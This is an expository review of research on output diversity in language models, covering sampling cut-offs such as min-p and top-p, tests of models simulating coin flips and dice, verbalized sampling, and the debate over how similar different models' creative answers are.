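Banayeeanzade and colleagues then tested what would happen if a decoder could recognize valid tokens. For the first two steps, their *oracle filter* allowed only tokens labeled valid, and then the model continued normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried a grid of temperatures and cut-offs and took the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8. In the table, embedding diversity is the mean pairwise distance, and a lower Self-BLEU is better.

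| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The valid tokens that ordinary cut-offs miss can therefore lead to noticeably different answers. But the embedding scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 around these averages, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence for ranking the ordinary methods. The oracle also drew uniformly from about 1,000 valid tokens, so part of its advantage may come from spreading probability evenly rather than from removing invalid tokens.

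### How small losses multiply

A cut-off that loses a few valid options at every step can lose nearly all valid answers by the end. Suppose that at 20 steps in an answer, any cut-off with a precision of at least 95% loses at least a fifth of the valid continuations. If 90% of answers must be valid, precision can fall below 95% at no more than two of these steps, because $0.95^3$ is 0.86. The other eighteen each lose a fifth or more, so at most $0.8^{18}$, or 1.8%, of the valid answers remain reachable.

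Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove the general version. Let $m$ be the number of hard steps, where keeping the precision loss at or below $\eta$ forces a recall loss of at least $\rho$, both measured as negative logarithms. Any cut-off rule with a validity of at least $1-\delta$ then satisfies

$$\text{recall} \le \exp\!\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

whenever the outer bracket is positive. The rule may choose a different cut-off at every step, so the result covers top-k, top-p, min-p and any other method that keeps only the top of the ranking.

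However, the proof assumes that the program draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real samplers draw tokens according to the model's probabilities, so unlikely invalid tokens do much less harm. In the metaphor example, uniform draws from all 35 words would be valid 11% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary sampling at temperature 1. The number of hard steps in a real answer is also unknown, because the labeling experiment went only three tokens deep.

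### When probability falls too steeply

Ordinary sampling can keep rare valid answers reachable without producing many invalid ones, but the rare answers stay rare. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a distribution *shape calibrated* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to. When a model is asked to name a random US state, "New" should be four times as likely as "Ohio", because it can lead to New Hampshire, New Jersey, New Mexico or New York.

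Curves fitted to the logits of three models had the same shape across several tasks. Among the most probable tokens, probability falls by a roughly constant factor with each rank. Further down, it falls much more slowly, leaving a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the top tokens, but it also raises the probability of thousands of tail tokens, including invalid ones.

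Their second theorem shows that a steep distribution limits diversity even when the ranking is perfect. It makes four assumptions:

- All valid answers have the same length.
- The number of valid next tokens depends only on the position in the answer.
- The valid tokens rank above all the invalid ones.
- Each token's probability is a constant fraction $q$ of the one ranked just above it, though $q$ can differ between positions.

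If only the temperature changes, any distribution with a validity of at least $1-\epsilon$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Div}(p) \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $m$ is now the number of branching steps, those with at least two valid tokens. The constant $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

A step with two valid tokens has a validity of about $1-q^2$, so 99% validity requires $q=0.1$. The first valid token is then ten times as likely as the second, and the step's diversity is 0.68. Ten such steps give a validity of 0.90 and a diversity of about 0.02. As the required validity approaches 1, the top token takes nearly all the probability at every step, so a step with two or more valid options effectively keeps one. Ten of these branching steps leave at most $1/2^{10}$, about one thousandth, of the possible diversity.

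This result depends on the assumption of a constant fraction. If a model gave two valid tokens equal probability and almost nothing to the rest, validity and diversity could both be close to 1. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present the assumption as a convenient approximation, and real distributions need not follow it at every step. The theorem also covers only temperature. A cut-off just below the last valid token would remove the invalid tail, and the temperature could then rise without lowering validity.

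### Random digits and US states

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested these ideas on two small tasks that didn't need a judge. In one, they asked models for two, three or four random digits separated by commas, then calculated the exact probability of every valid string at each temperature. With Olmo 3 7B, a few strings were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the rarer valid strings, but moved even more to invalid output. The trade-off was worse for longer strings, as the theorem predicts, and worse still when the prompt also restricted the sum of the digits.

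The experiment used a *cut-off oracle* to separate the effects of bad ranking from those of a badly placed cut-off. At each step, the oracle receives the number of valid next tokens, but not which tokens are valid, and keeps that many from the top of the model's ranking.

When asked to name a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B reached a validity and a diversity of 1.0 with the cut-off oracle. The model therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the errors came only from where the ordinary methods put the cut-off. Those methods fell short at every setting tested because the number of valid tokens changes from step to step. Dozens are valid at the start, but only four can follow "New". No fixed $k$ suits both steps, and neither a fixed cumulative probability nor a fixed ratio to the top token reliably separated valid tokens from invalid ones.

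Ranking was a bigger problem for some of the digit tasks. Without a restriction on the sum, the cut-off oracle often scored close to perfect across four model families, though Llama 3.1 8B was a partial exception. With the restriction, the oracle scored well below perfect, so some invalid tokens must have outranked valid ones.

These answers are very short, and it is always clear which ones are valid. The tasks show that both failures occur, but not how much each contributes to sameness in stories or essays. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest decoders that use a separate signal of validity, or training that preserves more of the valid options.

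### Does min-p raise diversity?

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main accuracy results compare it with top-p on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral 7B answered correctly.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
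|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p keeps answers usable at temperatures where top-p produces gibberish. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any result in the table. These figures also don't measure diversity.

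Nguyen and colleagues ran a more direct test, plotting accuracy on GSM8K against the variety of the correct answers' embeddings for 20 settings of each method. Min-p generally achieved a better combination of the two. They also asked people to rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and 54 participants passed the attention checks. In the high-diversity condition at temperature 1, min-p averaged 7.74 out of 10 for diversity and top-p averaged 7.04.

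*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the human ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling with no cut-off. Plain sampling scored 7.66 for diversity in the condition above, almost the same as min-p. The original paper had also pooled all conditions into one statistical test. One condition used top-p at 0.1, a very strict cut-off that received a diversity rating of only 2.40 at temperature 1.

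Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve separate tests in the high-diversity condition, comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests before correction for multiple comparisons. After correction, it was significantly better in only one, which measured quality at temperature 3, not diversity. A study of this size could miss a small effect, so these results don't prove that min-p has none. All participants also read the same three stories per condition, so the ratings are weak evidence of how varied other stories from the same settings would be.

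Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study with full-length stories, applying the temperature before the cut-off. They read the results as support for min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p beat the other methods only at settings where its own quality and diversity ratings were lower than at milder ones. Someone who can choose the temperature would therefore gain nothing from that advantage.

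The reanalysis also compared accuracy on GSM8K across 31 temperatures and up to six cut-offs per method, with the same number of tries for each method. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title, reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After a correction to the prompt format, min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models. This sweep is good evidence against a general accuracy advantage for min-p, but it didn't measure diversity, so it doesn't test Nguyen and colleagues' plot of accuracy against variety.

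For a third line of evidence, GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's creative writing with writing from plain sampling at temperature 1. The best min-p setting won 56.5% of comparisons, but the same setting with another random seed won 52.9%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. Picking the best of many noisy scores favors the method with the most attempts.

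Min-p is useful for someone who needs a high temperature, but the evidence doesn't establish that it produces more valid variety than other well-tuned methods. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned every method they compared, and min-p came between top-k and top-p. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that if min-p fails to make answers less alike, this is therefore weak evidence against other remedies, such as rewording the prompt.

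### Comparing methods over a range of settings

According to Schaeffer's blog post, the reanalysis began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to believe that he could make any method win by choosing which results to present. Comparing methods at one setting each makes this easy to do, even by accident. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a cut-off meant to be independent of temperature, tests each competing method at a single cut-off, such as 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p. If its method wins, the reader can't tell whether the rule is better or the other methods' settings were unsuitable.

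A fairer test runs every method over a range of temperatures and cut-offs and plots validity against diversity, so that the methods can be compared at the same validity. Each method should get the same number of settings, and the final scores should come from prompts that weren't used to choose those settings. *Control the Temperature* (2025) comes closer to this by summarizing each method's whole trade-off between quality and diversity in one score, though it tried three values for top-p and min-p and only two for some other methods. It measures diversity only among correct answers, which stops nonsense from raising the score. But the number of correct answers varies, and a measure based on distinct n-grams tends to be higher for smaller sets.

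A different kind of rule shows why validity and diversity should be reported together. *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) removes tokens from the top of the ranking instead of the tail. When at least two tokens exceed a probability threshold, it sometimes removes all of them except the least probable. In the metaphor example at temperature 1, a threshold of 0.1 would remove "river" and keep "thief". Doing this every time would lower validity from 0.89 to 0.73 and diversity from 0.61 to 0.57, because "river" could no longer appear. Doing it half the time would raise diversity to 0.81 but lower validity to 0.81.

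On 24 creative prompts, Weidmann and colleagues found that their method, XTC, increased distinct-2, while top-p at 0.95 lowered it below plain sampling. They also tested instruction following with Llama 3.3 70B. A mild version of XTC that kept most of the gain in distinct-2 reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, while raising the temperature to match that distinct-2 reduced accuracy by 8.8 points. Matching the methods on distinct-2 makes this comparison more informative than two separate scores would be, though distinct-2 can rise through rewording alone.

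The share of outputs that must be valid depends on the use. A person brainstorming can quickly discard a bad metaphor and may accept 80%, while a company that sends answers to customers without reviewing them will need a much higher share and have less variety.

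## Tests in which the correct distribution is known

When a model is asked to flip a coin or roll a die, the possible results are known and the request determines their correct probabilities. By contrast, nobody can list all the valid stories about a bear or say how common each should be. A program can also read each flip or roll without judging its meaning, and the error is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. In an early study of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin point out that a model's individual answers can be good even when their overall distribution is not.

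Suppose a tester asks a model for a fair coin toss in many separate calls, and the model answers heads 80% of the time. The total variation distance from the target is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8 - 0.5| + |0.2 - 0.5|\big) = 0.3$$

Ten calls are too few to show that a model's coin flips are biased, because a fair coin gives a split of 8 to 2 or wider about 11% of the time. Even for a fair coin, the measured distance from an even split averages 0.12 with ten tosses and 0.04 with a hundred, so a tester should compare the model's distance with what a real random number generator gets from the same number of draws.

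### A thousand calls or one long list

Each separate call is a new draw from the model's output distribution for the prompt. A request for 1,000 tosses in one answer is a single draw from a distribution over lists, and each toss can depend on the earlier ones. For example, a model might start with heads 80% of the time and then strictly alternate. Its distance from a fair coin would be 0.3 when measured over separate calls for one toss each, but zero within a list of 1,000, which would always contain exactly 500 heads even though the first toss determines all the others.

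In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 named distributions, using both lists and separate calls, at temperature 1 with no cut-off. A model passed if a statistical test did not reject its 1,000 numbers at the 1% level. With lists, the best model, GPT-4o, passed on six distributions and the median model on one. With separate calls, one model passed on one distribution and the other ten passed on none. For a coin that should give 1 in 70% of tosses, six models had errors of 0.31 or 0.32 in separate calls, about what a model would get by answering 1 every time.

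Models may do better with lists partly because they can balance a list as they write it. GPT-4o's list for the 70% coin was within 0.0001 of the target, while a random number generator gives exactly 700 ones in 1,000 draws less than 3% of the time. One such list among eleven models could be luck. But the statistical tests assume independent draws, so they can't distinguish a balanced list from a random one, and the alternating model above would pass them.

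Pass rates also depend on the number of draws. A coin that gives heads 55% of the time would fail this test about 70% of the time with 1,000 tosses, but only about 5% of the time with 100. A distance is easier to compare across studies. For numbers, Zhao and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability has to move along the number line to turn one distribution into the other. Always answering 0.5 when asked for a uniform number between 0 and 1 would give a distance of 0.25. Most of the models scored between 0.15 and 0.17 when each number was drawn in a separate call.

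Zhao and colleagues tested two models at several sample sizes and report that the error grew with larger samples. This makes sense for lists, where mistakes can build up. With separate calls, no call has access to the others, so any rise in error must come from chance or from a change in the service.

Models fail in the same way on everyday requests. Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with the correct answer placed at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B 47% of the time and at D 5.5% of the time. When asked for coat colors spread evenly over seven options, Llama 3.3 chose green 96% of the time. An ordinary program could avoid both problems by drawing the letter or color at random and including it in the prompt.

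### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The prompts in these tests stated the target distribution, so missing information can't explain the errors. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, measured the gap between recognizing a distribution and sampling from it. They showed Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin tosses made by a Python program and asked whether each set came from a coin with a particular bias. The model was very good at recognizing when the stated bias was wrong. When they showed it tosses it had generated itself, it often judged that they did not match the coin it had been simulating, except when the probability of heads was 0 or 1.

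One recorded answer shows how this can happen. The prompt asked for a 0 or a 1, with a 75% probability of a 1. The model correctly divided the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.75, wrote that it had no random number generator, chose a number from the larger part, and answered 1. Describing the method correctly does not ensure that the model will answer 0 a quarter of the time. Gu, De and colleagues report the same mismatch between models' internal probability estimates and their sampled outputs in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, and argue that it matters for agents that have to act at random.

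Xiao and colleagues then tested 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They made 100 separate calls for each coin and added up the total variation distances. Averaged over four ways of wording the request, the totals for four models were between 19.8 and 21.0, or about 0.2 per coin. Even a perfect generator would total about 3 because of chance variation. For Llama, stating the probability of a 1 gave a total of 25.4, while one wording that stated both probabilities gave 12.5. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

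### Verbalized rejection sampling

*Rejection sampling* is a standard way to get draws from one distribution by filtering draws from another. Xiao and colleagues turned it into a prompt. Suppose the target is a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.2:

1. A Python program tosses a fair coin.
2. The program puts the result into a prompt that also describes the target coin and the fair coin.
3. The model reasons about the case and answers T to accept the toss or F to reject it.
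4. The program keeps accepted tosses, discards the others, and repeats the procedure until it has 100.

The correct probability of accepting a toss $x$ is

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the target, $Q$ is the fair coin and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. Here $M$ is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the model should accept every 0 and a quarter of the 1s. Out of 100 tosses, this leaves 50 zeros and 12.5 ones on average, and 20% of the accepted tosses are ones.

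The method reduced Llama's total distance from 19.8 to 6.1, and about half of the remaining distance is chance variation that a perfect generator would also show. For most combinations of model and wording, the method reduced the distance by more than half.

This is surprising because the model still has to make a random choice in the third step, but arithmetic explains much of it. If the model accepts every 0 and a share $a$ of the 1s, the final share of ones is $a/(1+a)$, which changes more slowly than $a$. A model that accepts 35% of the ones instead of 25% ends up with 26% ones instead of 20%. The error shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, whereas in direct sampling it would stay at 10. For a fair target coin, the model only has to accept everything, so all the randomness comes from Python.

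The prompt also accounts for some of the improvement. When Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1, which removes the outside randomness, Llama's total was 11.9, still better than direct sampling. The model often left $M$ out of its calculation. Telling it to include $M$ corrected the mathematics but raised the total from 11.9 to 18.5, and from 6.1 to 7.4 in the full method. The improvement from the prompt therefore did not come from calculating the right acceptance probability.

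Xiao and colleagues defend the method for settings where a model can't run code. But the method needs fair coin tosses, or at least an equal number of zeros and ones, and a program that can supply those could usually sample from the target distribution directly. They suggest the idea may be more useful for distributions that people can describe but not write as a formula, if models are better at judging samples than at producing them.

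### Verbalized sampling and typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) proposes a simpler change to the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee "with their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. The paper argues that a post-trained model collapses to the most typical response for each kind of request. A request for one joke therefore tends to produce a particular joke, whereas the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

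The paper traces mode collapse to *typicality bias*, a tendency of the people who rate answers to prefer familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have found similar preferences elsewhere, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen before. The paper models the reward for an answer $y$ as its true usefulness plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

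$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias; the full model also has a noise term. Preference training maximizes the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The optimal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

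Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as sampling the base model's complete answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, that temperature is 0.5. If the base model then gives "Time is a river" twice the probability of an equally useful metaphor, "Time is a thief", the trained model will give it four times the probability.

The paper tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, the one more probable under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. But the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, and therefore better. The estimates also use probability per token, while the theory uses the probability of the whole answer, so they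 are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also narrows models' output distributions considerably and doesn't use preference ratings.

The paper tested the prompt on GPT, Gemini, Claude and several other models. The table gives averages over models, with the number of answers held equal within each test. The diversity scores are percentages based on the average embedding distance.

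| Test | One answer per call | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls: KL divergence from uniform | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Questions with many answers: KL divergence from uniform | 3.14 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Same questions: share of valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories: diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

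The paper's headline figure, a 1.6- to 2.1-fold increase in diversity for creative writing, compares the last column with the first. The increase over a plain list is only 6% to 20%. Human raters, who scored dissimilarity on a four-point scale, found a similar pattern for jokes. Single answers scored 1.83, lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. Asking for probabilities made more of a difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Factual accuracy and refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

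Lists can also be very predictable even when most faces have nearly equal totals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 600 die rolls in lists of five. Four faces came up 120 times each, one came up 117 times and the last came up only 3 times. With 120 lists, these counts suggest that nearly every list contained the same five faces once each. Five rolls of a fair die are all different only about 9% of the time.

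The example of naming a US state has a similar problem. Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" in 95 of 100 separate calls. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states in 100 answers, and California appeared 5 times. But those 100 answers came from five lists of 20, and five identical lists of 20 different states would have produced the same counts.

Liu and colleagues asked models to list every answer they could think of, and found that also asking for probabilities made no consistent difference. On simple questions with many answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones without probabilities and 87.2% with them. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore seems to come from asking for several answers at once.

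### Models that vary too much

These remedies assume that models are too narrow, which is not always true. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model $q$ with a target $p$ using the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers match:

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Two tosses of the coin that gives heads 80% of the time match with probability 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin, so the collision ratio $C(q)/C(p)$ is 1.36. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much variety, or *over-dispersion*. For example, if the target coin gives heads 90% of the time and the model's coin gives heads 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.63. Like entropy, the ratio compares only breadth, not which answers are common.

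Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with two to four billion parameters on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Complete programs almost never match exactly, so the team replaced exact matching with a similarity score based on how many edits would turn one program's structure into the other's. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Before fine-tuning, programs from the two Qwen models varied more than the human programs, and those from the two Gemma models varied less. The median ratios of model variation to human variation ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four ratios toward 1.

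Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and a problem has many more incorrect programs than correct ones.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make the match worse. On questions from the General Social Survey, one Qwen model started with a ratio close to 1, rose to 2.22 with little training data, then fell back toward 1 as the data increased. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on three surveys.

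Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities must converge if the distributions do:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. If the divergence from a fair coin to the model's coin is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1 and the ratio is at most 1.2. The guarantee is much weaker for broad targets. With 1,000 equally likely answers, two answers match with probability 0.001, so a difference of 0.1 would allow a ratio of about 100.

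### Training on named distributions

CodeNet supplies real examples of the target. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether training on artificial number tasks improves a model's *distributional calibration* (how closely its answer frequencies match a target) more generally. They fine-tuned 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and kept 12 others for testing.

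One version of the training uses *soft targets*, which give the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the target is a uniform number from 1 to 12 and each digit is a token. Four of the twelve numbers start with "1", so that token should have a probability of 4/12. After "1", the tokens "0", "1" and "2" and the end of the answer should each have a probability of 1/4. Training minimizes the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's.

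The other version uses *hard targets*. A program draws a number from the distribution, and the model trains on it as if it were the right answer. Each example shows only one outcome, so the model needs many new draws for each prompt. In the main experiments, this version used about ten times as many updates as the soft-target version.

Baldelli and colleagues used each model's logits to calculate the KL divergence from the correct next-token probabilities to the model's. They also drew 1,000 separate answers per prompt and measured the Wasserstein distance from the target distribution, scaled by the target's width. The KL divergence requires no sampled answers, but it penalizes a model for writing 0.5 where the target has 0.50000. The Wasserstein distance avoids this formatting problem, although a single absurd answer can dominate it. GPT-OSS 20B once returned about 10<sup>31</sup> for a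 distribution with a mean of 1.

Both kinds of training typically reduced the Wasserstein distance by a factor of two to four and the KL divergence by a factor of about ten, including on families that the models had not trained on. Changing the temperature alone could not match these results. However, the models still had a quarter to a half of their original sampling error. Baldelli and colleagues say that a random number generator is exact and takes less computation when someone can write the distribution down.

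### From dice to open-ended text

A die roll has six possible outcomes with known probabilities, and a model has to get only one or a few token probabilities right to simulate a fair roll. A story involves hundreds of such choices, and a model that chooses fairly among opening words can still produce the same plot every time. Conversely, a model that rolls too many fours may still write varied stories.

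Baldelli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether models that simulate dice rolls better also give more varied answers to other prompts. They ran each of 102 prompts 100 times, asking for things like a random city or animal, and measured the share of distinct answers. They also ran NoveltyBench, whose utility score rewards answers that are both new and good, and a set of short tests of general ability. The table gives results before and after training with soft targets.

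| Model | Different answers | NoveltyBench utility | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% → 40% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% → 19% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.46 → 0.33 |

Utility rose for eight of the twelve models, so training on numbers can improve open-ended answers. But GPT-OSS 20B's answers became more varied and less useful, and both Llama models' answers became less varied. When writing multiple-choice questions, GPT-OSS 20B placed the correct answers much more evenly after training, but far fewer of its outputs were usable.

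The clearest loss of ability was in school mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models less likely to work through problems. Each ability test had only 100 questions, so small changes in the last column may be noise.

The correct distribution is also less clear for a random city than for a die roll. Choosing uniformly from a list of cities would make Tokyo as likely as a small city, while choosing in proportion to population would make it far more likely. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so a higher share of different answers doesn't show that a model is closer to the correct distribution.

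## Are models' creative answers too alike?

There is no correct distribution of answers to a request for a story, so a score for how similar a model's stories are means little without a baseline. The most useful baseline would be stories people wrote in response to the same request, but researchers have rarely collected these.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Sameness could matter because a model's suggestions can help each writer while making the work of all writers less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in an online experiment. Some writers got ideas for a short story from a language model, and others worked alone. Evaluators rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were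 also more similar to one another than the stories written alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from the tool but writers as a group produce a narrower range of new work.

Suppose 100 writers would have come up with 60 different plots on their own, but a model offers each of them one of the same three plots, all better than most writers' own. Every story may improve, but an editor who receives all 100 will find only three plots. Variety would not have fallen if the model had offered each writer a different plot. The loss of variety therefore depends on how much the model repeats itself across users, which no single user can see.

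Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, in which writing with an instruction-tuned model made the content of people's texts less diverse. The effect on individual creativity is less consistent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, describes a finding that working with a language model improved people's creativity on simple tasks but reduced it on complex ones, where people fixated on the model's suggestions. The review concludes that the evidence does not establish a single mechanism behind such effects.

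People also come up with similar ideas without AI. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) therefore examines how much more similar those ideas become when people use the same model. A diversity score for model outputs can't show this, because it contains no information about what people would have written without the model.

Whether answers are too alike also depends on which similarities count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only in relation to a stated context. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A hundred such stories could have different plots and still all share the nurse's gender and type of relationship, which matters to some readers.

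### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models repeat both themselves and one another. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 English requests with no single correct answer, taken from the WildChat conversations. GPT-4o sorted the requests into six broad categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. Human annotators agreed with its labels 74.7% of the time.

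The main experiments used 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a single model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

In another test, they pooled all 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the 50 would come from about 22 models if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 truly diverse sources.

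### What 0.8 has to be compared with

To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever wrote them, because they share a subject.

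Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence in September 2026, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They replaced the easy comparison with a harder one, between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm to group the answers by their embeddings, then paired answers from different groups. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per request and assigned each to one core idea, without using embeddings.

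| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labeled by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test with min-p, and their figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. Two different ideas on the same subject would thus score about 0.7, and a fifth to a third of such pairs score above 0.8. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 arises because both texts answer the same request.

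Some of the effect survives. Pairs of answers to the same request pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas do. The figures also imply a rough minimum for how often ideas repeat. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that express the same idea, and suppose that every one of those pairs passes 0.8, which is the most they could contribute. With the 20% figure for the other pairs,

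$$s + 0.20\,(1-s) = 0.61$$

which gives $s \approx 0.51$. With the 32% figure, $s$ is about 0.43. If some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, the true share must be higher. So two answers to the same request seem to share an idea at least four times in ten. This is only approximate, because the rows of the table come from different sets of answers.

That is a lot of repetition, but it doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people do. Any collection of answers, human or model, would have a ratio above 1 if some of the answers shared an idea. The different-idea pairs also all come from models, so a shared style could have raised their similarity. If so, pairs of human answers with different ideas would score below 0.7, and the models would look more alike in comparison.

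### One river and few weavers

The most striking example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. In the paper's first version, Jiang and colleagues wrote that 25 models' answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. They based this on a plot that reduces the answers' embeddings to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues made such a plot from the 43 models' answers, it captured only 18% of the variance in the embeddings.

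Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each answer compares time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the 43 models, and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, a river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. There is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. As a check, another instance of the same model labeled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The two instances agreed on whether a river was present in 98 answers from the first set and all 100 from the second.

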